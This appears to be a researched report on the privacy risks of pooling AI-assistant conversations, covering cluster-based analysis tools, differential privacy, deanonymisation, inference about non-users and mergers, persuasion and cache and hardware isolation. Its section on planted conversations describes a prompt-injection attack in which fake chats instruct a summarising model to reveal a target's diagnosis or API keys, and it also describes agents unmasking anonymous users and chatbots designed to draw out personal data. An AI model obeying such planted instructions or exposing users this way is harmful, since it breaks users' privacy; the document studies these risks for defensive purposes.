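A minimum group size is based on the assumption that information is safe to publish if it comes from enough people. This usually works for facts about individuals. If 10,000 people ask about divorce, publishing the total exposes none of them. But a merger can be the companies' secret even if hundreds of their employees know about it, so a large group doesn't make it safe to publish.

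Suppose a provider's software suppresses any cluster with fewer than 100 accounts, and 500 employees of two freight companies ask for help with letters, budgets and staffing plans for a merger. Their conversations pass the minimum, but the software would have suppressed the cluster if only three directors had asked. The rule therefore protects the secret only while few people are discussing it. Raising the minimum to 1,000 would hide this merger but not one that involved 5,000 employees.

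The other safeguards would still help. The first model should remove the companies' names, and the final check should reject a description that identifies an organisation. But a description could mention, without naming them, two refrigerated-freight companies combining their depots in the same three ports, and someone in the industry might recognise them, just as the Imperial team recognised the software project from its distinctive phrases.

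Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a company's private software would show up in the same way, because many unrelated users would have to be using it and the pilot excluded business accounts. These are good reasons, but the minimum applies to the number of accounts, not employers. If the 500 employees used personal accounts, they would look like 500 unrelated people. Requiring several employers per cluster would protect company secrets better, but a provider often does not know where its consumer users work.

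Random sampling protects the merger more than the minimum does. For example, if a study sampled 250,000 of 250 million conversations, it would include, on average, 0.5 of the 500 conversations about the merger. The risk is greater when a provider analyses all its logs or first selects the conversations about one subject. Anthropic's tool can select conversations this way, and Anthropic used it to study conversations about US politics before the 2024 election.

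A minimum group size also gives little protection if the descriptions quote users. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the descriptions included quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically deleting personal details stopped the leaks but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

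The deletion rules included patterns designed to match the planted strings, which makes that success less impressive. The minimum cluster size also counted conversations rather than people, so one person with 25 similar chats could have formed a publishable cluster. The leak rate does not apply directly to Anthropic's tool, which writes descriptions from summaries and does not quote conversations.

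OpenAI reduces the risk of unexpected disclosures by choosing its categories in advance. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes the method. A tool called Privacy Filter removes personal details, then five language-model classifiers, each with up to 333 labels to choose from, label each chat. OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users.

With fixed labels, conversations about the merger would only add to the count for a broad subject such as business writing, rather than form their own category. But OpenAI could miss a new use of ChatGPT that none of its labels described. Annamalai and colleagues add that an unusual combination of labels could still single out a rare conversation, but they did not test an attack on OpenAI's system.

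### Planted conversations

An attacker could also get around a minimum cluster size by planting fake conversations. In the attack that Annamalai and colleagues tested, the attacker knows a few facts about a target and uses them to write conversations resembling the target's own. If the tool groups these with the target's conversation, the cluster can meet the minimum even though it contains only one genuine conversation. The planted conversations also include instructions meant to make the summarising model reveal the target's private information.

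Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Anthropic's tool. They mixed artificial medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. For each of 100 targets, the attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to discover the diagnosis. A language model that guessed from those three facts alone was right 22% of the time.

In the main test, the attacker answered only when a cluster description revealed an answer. With Qwen, a family of openly available models, the attacker answered for 65% of targets, and 98.4% of those answers were right. With Claude models, it answered for 17% of targets, and every answer was right. The widely quoted 65% therefore comes from a version that Anthropic does not use, but the Claude result is still a serious failure.

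The attack was less effective in larger collections of chats. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the version with Claude models exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is imprecise because it is only two of the 100 targets, but both diagnoses were correct.

Annamalai and colleagues applied the final privacy check to 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a diagnosis, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top score of 5. The checking model's stated reasons were that there were no names or locations and that age, gender and medical symptoms were common details. It assessed each detail separately and missed what the details revealed together.

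The attack can also expose company secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords for software services. In a separate test with Claude models, it recovered 56 of 100 invented keys from programming conversations. But the users in these conversations had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made it more likely to appear in the summaries.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so attackers would not know when to plant their conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to end up in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and get past both automated and human review.

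Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outside researchers gives those researchers, and people they know, a motive to plant conversations and inside knowledge of the study. They argue that users' privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a large number of conversations, possibly millions. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this. The Imperial team's test does not resolve this question, because the testers worked from finished results and planted no conversations.

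Anthropic has the better argument for large random samples. Planting more conversations does not make the target's own conversation more likely to be sampled. If a study includes 1 conversation in 1,000, even someone with 200 conversations about an illness has only an 18% chance of having at least one selected.

The attack is more worrying for a small study or one on a narrow subject, which might include most of the relevant conversations. In its threat model, Anthropic considers dishonest researchers separately from outsiders who plant conversations. But a researcher who told an outside accomplice the study's question in advance would remove one of the obstacles Anthropic relies on.

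### Adding noise to the results

URANIA, the differentially private system from Liu and colleagues at Google, does not depend on a model following privacy instructions. It analyses conversations in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and the software converts the summary into numbers.
2. The software calculates the cluster centres with random noise and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It keeps the assignments private.
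3. It adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters that seem too small.
4. A model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, using a list drawn up beforehand. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
5. Another model writes a description from those keywords alone.

The last model receives only keywords, so an instruction hidden in a conversation cannot reach it, and it cannot copy a user's password or phone number from the conversation. The keyword list has to be safe as well, so Liu and colleagues built it either from public chats or from private ones with added noise.

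Differential privacy reduces the detail in URANIA's results. Liu and colleagues compared the system with a version without differential privacy. With no noise, URANIA covered 91% of that version's topics. Coverage was 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, well above the usual guideline of about 1.

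A language model that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred URANIA's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored their descriptions separately.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on URANIA. The attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time with an ε of 25, depending on the model, and 58% to 100% of the time with an ε of 50. In theory, an ε of 25 guarantees almost no privacy, so the noise gave more protection in this test than the theory would suggest.

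In *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tried to recover some of the lost detail. Their system starts with the questions analysts want to answer, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them, and the system builds categories for each attribute. It finds some categories in the conversations, adding noise to protect individuals, and a model suggests others from general knowledge. The system then publishes a table of artificial records whose statistics resemble those of the real conversations.

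Answers based on SHIP's table were right 63% of the time on questions about WildChat, at an ε of 1. The best alternative scored 45%, and URANIA scored 6%. The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for such questions, whereas URANIA helps analysts explore data without first deciding what to ask. SHIP's accuracy fell to 53% at an ε of 5, even though the privacy limit was looser, which suggests that chance affects the scores considerably. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote the URANIA, SHIP and CLIOPATRA papers, so comparisons by an independent group would be valuable.

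Google has used URANIA on its own users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. They obtained about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Custom Business Card Design and Content Edits", without looking at any image or individual prompt. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

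The total ε for all the published statistics was at most 0.04, far stricter than in the original URANIA tests. A large dataset helps make this possible, because the same amount of noise distorts a large count less than a small one. Google also selected conversations at random, which strengthens the privacy guarantee because any one conversation may not be in the sample.

The study illustrates how much commercial information the logs contain. Gemini recognised a brand in relatively few of the conversations about branding, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues suggest that some users may have been preparing new or speculative ventures.

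Google's guarantee, like the one in the original URANIA paper, applies to a single conversation. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a user with several conversations can influence both URANIA's clusters and many of the statistics it calculates from them.

Secrets that many people know remain exposed too. If 500 employees each had one conversation about the packaging for an unannounced product, their combined ε would be up to 20 even at Google's strict setting, so the product could still appear as a cluster. The keyword list might not contain the product's name, but a competitor might recognise the product from a few words about what it does.

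## What pooled conversations make possible, and whom it harms

Someone who could read pooled conversations might identify the people behind anonymous chats, learn about people who never used the assistant, uncover an organisation's plans, notice events early, or work out what persuades people. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

| Use | What the reader must pool | Who could do it | Evidence |
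|---|---|---|---|
| Naming anonymous users | One person's chats, with public web pages or chats from a known account | The provider, or anyone else who obtains the text | Demonstrated, mainly for people with a public profile |
| Learning about non-users | Chats by people who know them | The provider or an intruder | Demonstrated on social networks, plausible for chats |
| Inferring an organisation's plans | Chats by people who each know part of the plan | The provider or an intruder | Plausible if hundreds of people discuss the plan, conjecture if only a few do |
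| Noticing events early | Counts of topics by place and date | The provider, or an agency that receives its counts | Demonstrated with web searches, though unreliably; plausible for chats |
| Improving persuasion and advertising | Many users' chats and what the users did next | The provider, or a company with its own chatbot | Demonstrated in trials, with mixed results for personal data |

### Putting names to anonymous chats

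Removing the names from a text used to give its author some protection, because finding the author could take an investigator hours. A language model that can search the web now does the same work for a few dollars. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, researchers chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links and asked an AI agent to identify each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to name almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

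Having more text from the same person makes matching much easier. The researchers also split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were right, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Pooling a person's sessions would give anyone reading them a similar advantage.

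Matching people to their accounts gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but less than one might expect. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, their success rate fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. They estimate it would still be about 27% with 100 million. But these users had publicly linked their own accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who wanted to stay anonymous.

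In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on the web pages of a real person who had disclosed their identity on Reddit. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. In six of the fifteen set-ups, the answers that the models rated as highly confident were right 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could therefore discard the less confident answers and trust the rest.

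Real interviews were much harder to match to people. Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so some correct guesses may have gone unverified. The artificial interviews were also easier by design, since every subject had a website to find.

The most direct test of pooled chats is small. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave a web-searching agent 30 ChatGPT conversations together, from at most 12 people, with the names masked. The agent combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of some events, and correctly named one person. The agent also searched for the people behind 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, and named 10 whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records.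 The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests.

Unlike outsiders, a provider has a store of earlier chats from known accounts. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) simulated users who switch to a service that forwards their messages without revealing who sent them. The simulated provider searched its old chats for the closest match to each anonymous one. It linked at least one chat to the right account for 50% to 75% of people using a coding agent and up to about 10% of general users. With the same matching setting, it also wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier chats.

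The coding result comes from only about 30 people, but random guessing would have identified no more than 5% of them. Software that rewrote the messages to disguise their style made little difference. Rewriting protects someone only if it works on every chat, because the provider can identify them from a single chat where it fails.

Companies other than the provider also receive some chats. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 chatbots, found that ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a service that analyses how people use websites. Their privacy policies did not mention Clarity. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) explains how a tracking company that receives both a conversation's context and identifying details can link the two. A tracker on several chatbots could in principle pool conversations across rival providers, which no single provider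 can do.

### People who never used the assistant

People ask assistants about their bosses, patients, children and former partners, who may never have agreed to the provider's terms. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives an example from email, in which Alice and Bob let their provider analyse their messages and Alice writes to Bob about Carol, who has not agreed to the analysis.

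Pooling conversations makes Carol's position worse. Suppose her sister asks an assistant how to support someone after a miscarriage, her manager asks about the rules on sick leave, and a friend asks whether to lend her money. Each has a good reason to ask and reveals one thing about Carol. A reader who recognised her in all three chats would know more about her year than her sister, manager or friend does.

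Research on social networks shows that this kind of inference can work. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used Facebook friendships among students at five American universities and treated some of the students as non-members. From the members' friendships and their contacts with non-members, software could predict which non-members knew each other. The predictions generally improved as more people joined and shared their address books. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports a similar finding by the researcher Garcia, who cautioned that platforms could build profiles of non-members but that his work did not show they were doing so.

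*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) makes the stronger claim that a person's social ties alone can provide 95% of the accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting that person's online activity. This is a theoretical limit, and does not mean that friends' posts reveal 95% of someone's secrets.

There is less evidence about AI assistants. Chen and colleagues reviewed assistants that involve other people and recorded 123 cases in which someone besides the main user was affected. In only eight was that person someone whose information had reached the assistant through a user's messages, files or other data. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), 23.9% of a model's inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them", including a guess that one of these people had suffered trauma.

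Such vague inferences can expose a relative's illness or wrongly attribute it to the user. Chats about other people are also often one-sided. Carol's former husband might describe her as unstable, and a profile built from his chats would record his opinion as fact. European data-protection law covers Carol even though she is not a user, but she can't have the profile corrected if she doesn't know it exists.

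### A merger in four conversations

Suppose Harrow Freight in Leeds secretly plans to merge with Calder Cold Haulage in Hull. Four people who have never met ask the same assistant for help:

- An employee in Harrow's payroll office asks how to combine two payrolls with different pay dates by April.
- A lawyer, naming nobody, asks whether two refrigerated-freight companies that overlap in three ports must notify the competition authority of a deal.
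- A banker asks for a check on a spreadsheet that values a haulage company with 1,900 staff and 43 depots.
- A woman whose husband manages Harrow's depots asks about schools in Hull. He starts work there in March, she adds, and has to keep it from his colleagues.

A careful reader would first estimate, before seeing any chats, how likely it was that these two companies were about to merge. Say the chance is 1 in 1,000. The reader then estimates each chat's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the chat would be if the merger were real than if it were not. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The ratios below are invented for illustration.

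| Chat | What it adds | Innocent explanation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a merger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Harrow may be absorbing another workforce | New payroll software | 4 | 0.4% |
| Lawyer | Two companies like Harrow and Calder may be planning a deal | Other companies, or a training exercise | 5 | 2% |
| Banker | The staff and depot numbers match Calder's annual report | Bankers value many companies in the hope of winning business | 10 | 17% |
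| Spouse | A Harrow manager is moving secretly to Calder's home city | He has taken a job with a competitor | 10 | 67% |

No chat comes close to revealing the merger alone. The fourth seems decisive only because the first three have already raised the odds 200-fold.

The calculation assumes that the innocent explanations are independent, which they may not be. If Harrow had bought a small depot in Hull, that could explain both the payroll question and the manager's move. The move would then add less evidence. If its likelihood ratio were 2.5 instead of 10, the final chance would be 33%.

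Searching for mergers also turns up coincidences. Among 10,000 pairs of companies with the same 1-in-1,000 chance, about 10 would be merging. Suppose all 10 left a trail of chats like this one, and 1 in 2,000 of the other pairs left a similar trail by accident. The reader would get about 15 alerts, of which about five would be false.

Even so, an uncertain guess could be worth a lot of money. If Calder's shares would rise 30% on news of a merger and otherwise stay put, a 67% chance makes the expected gain 20%. (Whether anyone could legally trade on it depends largely on what the provider had promised its users.)

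The closest experimental evidence comes from Ko and colleagues, who gave models pairs of tables. Each table described ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. Every task required information from both tables. When the user asked only for ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. When the user asked for a match, Claude 4.5 found it in at least 85% of cases.

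These results show that models can make the connection once they have the right records. Finding four related chats among billions is much harder, so inferring a plan from so few people remains conjecture. Inferring a plan is more plausible when hundreds of employees discuss it and their chats form a cluster. Lawyers and bankers also tend to use business accounts, whose contracts limit what the provider may do with their chats, though an intruder who stole the logs would ignore those limits.

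### Noticing events early

Google Flu Trends was the best-known attempt to detect disease from what people type. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu in the United States from web searches. It produced figures within about a day, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one or two weeks to collect reports from doctors. Google's researchers built it by comparing 50 million search terms with past flu figures and keeping 45 that closely matched them.

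The system missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in 2009, which came outside the normal flu season. After Google revised it, it began to overestimate flu levels. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, the system predicted more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC recorded. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

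Lazer and colleagues suggested two main reasons. With 50 million terms and only 1,152 flu figures to match, some terms fitted by chance. Searches for high-school basketball, for example, peak in winter, as flu does. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related terms, which probably led more people to search for flu without more of them being ill. Still, the searches combined with the CDC's older figures predicted flu better than either source did alone.

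Chats might track disease better than searches because people explain themselves. Someone who searches for "flu symptoms" may just be worried, while a chat may give the patient's age, temperature and the day the illness started. Health disclosures are also common in chats. Zaman and Hoque found explicit personal health information in 21.3% of the ChatGPT conversations they studied. About 16% of those, or 3.4% of all the conversations, involved acute complaints such as pain or rashes, or readings such as temperature. But they did not test whether these disclosures tracked the spread of any disease.

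An assistant could also distort its own data, as Google's search engine did. Ko and colleagues point out that assistants ask follow-up questions, which draw out details that users would not have typed into a search box. If a new version of a model began asking everyone with stomach cramps about fever, reports of fever would jump on the day of its release. An analyst could catch this error by checking whether the jump happened everywhere at once and comparing the chats with clinic records.

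Product faults may be easier to detect than flu. Hardly anyone asks why a particular model of heater smells of burning, so twenty such questions in a week would stand out without complicated statistics. A provider that passed the count to the manufacturer or a safety regulator might prevent a fire.

Unrest would be harder to predict, because people ask about protests they have seen on the news as well as protests they plan to join. Accurate predictions would also be more dangerous, because a government could use the number of chats to decide which city to watch and their contents to identify people to arrest.

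### Persuasion and advertising

An assistant could become more persuasive by learning what has worked on other users. The provider would give different users different replies, record what they did next and keep the version that worked best. This requires many users. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% in the share of users who buy something, for example, takes about 315,000 users per version under the usual statistical standards. Few researchers could run such a test, but a service with a billion users could run hundreds a week.

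Facebook demonstrated this kind of power during the 2010 US elections, when it showed 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote. Researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes. Its effect on any one person was tiny, and a smaller experiment would not have detected it.

In one of the largest trials of AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model personal information about the participant increased its effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them how to argue made them up to 27% more so. One of the training methods used earlier participants' conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. The models persuaded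 people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

Personal data made more of a difference in a smaller trial. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 facts such as its opponent's age, gender and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

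The larger trial is better evidence about the average effect, and it suggests that pooled chats may be more useful as a record of which arguments work than as a set of personal profiles. But participants in both trials supplied only a few facts about themselves, and neither trial tested a model that had read years of someone's conversations about money, health and family.

Personal data has a more obvious use in advertising, because a company that knows who is shopping for a pushchair can show them pushchairs without needing a clever argument. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements and posts in its other apps, although it excludes topics such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting. OpenAI's ad system can also use information from outside the current conversation.

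Models can also guess traits that users haven't stated. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a model to infer each person's country, gender and age group. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where 1 is perfect.

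The errors followed stereotypes. The model took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It labelled half the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Such mistakes matter little for shoe advertisements, but they could keep a woman from seeing an advertisement for an engineering job.

A company could also design its chatbot to collect more personal data. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people, in which chatbots instructed to seek personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective chatbots offered sympathy and told short stories about other people's experiences, and users considered them hardly more of a privacy risk than the ordinary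 ones. The trial shows that this method works, but it is not evidence that any major provider uses it. A company whose assistant depends on advertising does, however, have a commercial reason to use it.

### Who benefits and who pays

Many of the benefits require only counts. A health department could trace contaminated water, and a regulator could investigate a heater, without knowing anyone's name. Most harms of exposure require names, so a provider that shared only counts could deliver much of the benefit with less risk. The merger is an exception, because anyone who learned of it could profit without identifying any users.

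Exposure also harms people a model misidentifies. If a model attributed an anonymous chat about drug use to the wrong teacher, that teacher would have to prove that somebody else wrote it.

People may respond by saying less. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents regarded conversations with chatbots as sensitive. Chen and colleagues describe people with shared accounts who left out details, edited their messages or deleted their histories because others might read them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found a similar effect on Wikipedia, where visits to articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Someone too nervous to ask an assistant about chest pain could miss useful advice, and the public-health counts would become less accurate too.

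The provider gains the most from pooling, because it decides whether a health department, an advertiser or nobody receives the results. It might notice that a small company's customers were unhappy and launch a competing product, or learn from officials' questions which regulations they were considering. There is no public evidence that a provider has done either, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the provider's decisions would look like good judgement.

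A provider with more users can detect smaller changes and run more experiments, which may improve its products and attract still more users. A smaller competitor could copy the software but would not have the conversations. Requiring a large provider to share its data would reduce this advantage but would also give more companies access to people's private chats.

### Noise, and what others already know

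Sceptics can point out that most chats contain little worth combining. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in only 35% of conversations, and much of that data is a job title or a hobby. Ko and colleagues selected 30 conversations from 1,916 sessions and still confirmed only one name.

Specific facts are particularly hard to infer. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) examined the requests that AI agents send to outside services, such as maps, on a user's behalf. Linking a user's activity across several services supported stronger inferences than looking at one service, but only 35 of 16,000 attempts to infer a highly specific identifier succeeded.

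The noise protects people less than these figures suggest. A model can discard irrelevant chats with little computation, and Wen and Li's results show that some models can distinguish their more reliable guesses from the rest. A success rate of 3.4% is reassuring to one person, but among a billion users it would affect 34 million people. That rate comes from interviews about work and may not apply to ordinary chats, so the calculation shows only that a low rate can still affect many people.

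Sceptics also argue that data brokers, search engines and phone companies already have more information about people than any chatbot does. Zaman and Garimella tested part of this claim with 212 Indian participants who donated their ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT conversations were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Even the best scores for income and voting preference were only 0.62 and 0.52.

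Chats therefore add fairly little to what companies can already learn about an ordinary person's demographics. They add more about reasons and intentions, which people seldom explain to a search engine. A data broker might discover that a family in Leeds was looking at houses in Hull, but the husband's need to keep the move secret would appear only in the chat.

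## Technical guarantees that keep users' data apart

Technical isolation is meant to keep users' conversations apart even if an intruder gets in, the software fails, or the provider breaks a promise not to combine them. How well it works depends on who is trying to combine them. A measure that stops one user from reading another's chats may not stop the company that runs the service from combining them.

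### Non-interference

Computer scientists call complete isolation non-interference. Ana's data does not interfere with Ben if changing it changes nothing that Ben can observe. Let D and D′ be two versions of everything the users have typed, differing only in what Ana typed. Let O(D) be everything Ben can observe when the data is D, including the wording of replies, error messages and the time each reply takes. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the definition compares probabilities. For every such pair and every set E of possible observations, non-interference requires

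Pr[O(D) ∈ E] = Pr[O(D′) ∈ E].

This is the formula for differential privacy with ε and δ both set to zero. Setting them to zero makes a great difference to secrets that many people share, because ε is multiplied by the number of people involved. Even a small ε gives a merger almost no protection once 500 employees have discussed it, but with both values at zero, Ben would learn nothing about the merger however many employees discussed it.

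A service that fully met the definition would also block useful information from passing between users, so it could not train on their chats or let one user's assistant learn from another's mistakes. Even without such sharing, Ben could tell that other people were using the service, because busy servers reply more slowly. Real systems are designed only to keep the content of Ana's messages from affecting what Ben sees.

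The definition also applies to other observers. If the observer is the provider instead of Ben, most assistants don't meet it, because the provider can read what Ana typed. The table shows which observers each layer protects against.

| Layer | Other users | Intruders | Staff | The provider | A court | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate partitions and keys | Yes, unless the software fails | Only if they lack the keys | Only those without access | No | No | Stored chats, account details, times of use |
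| Separate caches | Yes, against timing attacks | No | No | No | No | Stored chats |
| No retention of logs | Limits what a fault can reveal | Protects past chats | Protects past chats | Only if it keeps its promise | Protects past chats, but a court may order the provider to keep new ones | Messages during processing, billing and connection records |
| Processing on the device | Yes | Yes, unless they break into the device | Yes | Yes, if the app sends nothing back | No central record, but police may search the device | Data on the device, and anything the assistant sends elsewhere |
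| Sealed hardware with attestation | Yes, unless the software fails | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, because it writes the software | No stored chats to demand | Time and size of requests, web searches, sometimes IP addresses |
| Telling the model to keep secrets | Weakly | No | No | No | No | Traces of the secret in ordinary replies |

### Partitions and keys

Providers normally label each stored chat with its owner's account, and the software returns only the chats that belong to the person asking. They can also encrypt each user's records with a separate key, so that an intruder who copies the disks gets unreadable text. Destroying a user's key makes every copy of that user's records unreadable, including backups. But the service needs the keys to show people their old chats, so anyone who takes over the running service can use the keys to read those chats. The provider can do the same, voluntarily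 or under a court order.

The software also has to match records to people correctly every time. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to a software library that fetched user data from a cache. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the data stayed in the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. The same fault may have revealed names, email addresses, and the last four digits of card numbers for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

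Partitions between users don't protect their data if anyone can query the whole database. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could query without a password. It contained users' chats and secret keys for the company's own systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz alerted it, but outsiders cannot tell whether somebody else had already copied the chats.

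### Timing leaks from shared caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Servers often cache the results so that another request beginning with the same text can skip that work. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the effect on a small open model. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first word took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

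If all users share one cache, response times can reveal what others have typed. An attacker sends a guess and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. The attacker needs only an ordinary account.

Guessing free text this way is usually hopeless. vLLM, a common program, stores text in blocks of 16 tokens, so the attacker would have to guess a whole block from about 10⁸³ possibilities. But many businesses use templates in which only one field changes. If that field is an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities, and checking a particular number takes a single request. Someone who knew a clinic's standard template could insert Maria Ortiz's name to find out whether the clinic had recently asked about her.

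Addagada cites an earlier attack on templates that recovered the disease in 62% of attempts but symptom descriptions in only 13.5%. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports recovering hidden information from up to 52.5% of prompts that contained secrets, and finds that the leak depends on prompt length, model size, hardware and server load. These experiments don't show how often anyone attacks commercial assistants this way.

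The usual remedy is to mix a secret value for each user into the cache's index, so that one user's text never matches another's. This removes the signal but also much of the saving. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that separating users increased the typical wait for the first word by about 45% on a medium-sized model under moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models under heavier load. Addagada proposes separating users only from the point where their prompts start to differ, and estimates by calculation that this would keep 93% of the benefit when most of the prompt is a shared template. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation.

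Yan and Zhang's system keeps the shared cache. It counts how many different continuations people try after the same opening and, once there are too many, delays fast replies so they look slow. This reduced the accuracy of three published attacks almost to that of random guessing. However, the system doesn't delay replies to the first few guesses, and an attacker who wants to check one name needs only one guess. Separate caches are safer when revealing a single yes-or-no answer would be harmful.

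### Keeping no logs, or never sending the text

A provider cannot leak or hand over a chat it no longer has. Some providers offer business customers "zero data retention", deleting each message and reply as soon as the request has been processed. OpenAI said that the 2025 preservation order did not affect customers with this arrangement, because it had not stored their messages or replies.

Customers generally have to trust the provider to keep their data apart. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the design of Apple's own system, explains that a provider's software update could accidentally start recording sensitive data, or a technician investigating a fault could log thousands of requests. Outside researchers would have no way to notice. Deleting messages still leaves other records, such as who paid for the service and when they used it.

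Processing data on the user's own device keeps it off the provider's servers. Apple points out that data held this way has no central point of attack, so pooling it would mean breaking into devices one at a time. Theft, malicious software and police searches can still expose the data on an individual device.

The main limitation is that phones and laptops can't run the largest models. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Apple's proofreading, rewriting and image generation features ran on a Mac, but summarising a text, turning it into a list or suggesting a reply to an email required Apple's servers. The software chose between them without telling the user, and no setting restricted processing to the device.

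### How a server proves what it is running

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to a server, but the server must decrypt it before the model can answer. Other methods compute directly on encrypted data. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, explains that these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but that running an AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

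Companies therefore use sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the memory of one part of the server and prevents the rest of the machine, including its administrators, from reading it. Attestation is the procedure by which such a server proves to a user's device which software it is running. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes it in detail:

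1. Meta calculates a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. It submits the hash to a log kept by another company, Cloudflare.
2. When the server starts, its AMD processor calculates the hash of the software it has loaded. That software then checks anything it loads later.
3. The user's phone sends the server a new random number.
4. The server creates a pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report that covers the hash, the random number and the public key, using a secret built into the chip.
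5. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip with recent security fixes, that the random number is the one it sent, and that Cloudflare has logged the software.
6. If every check succeeds, the phone sends the message in a form that only this server can decrypt. Otherwise it sends nothing.

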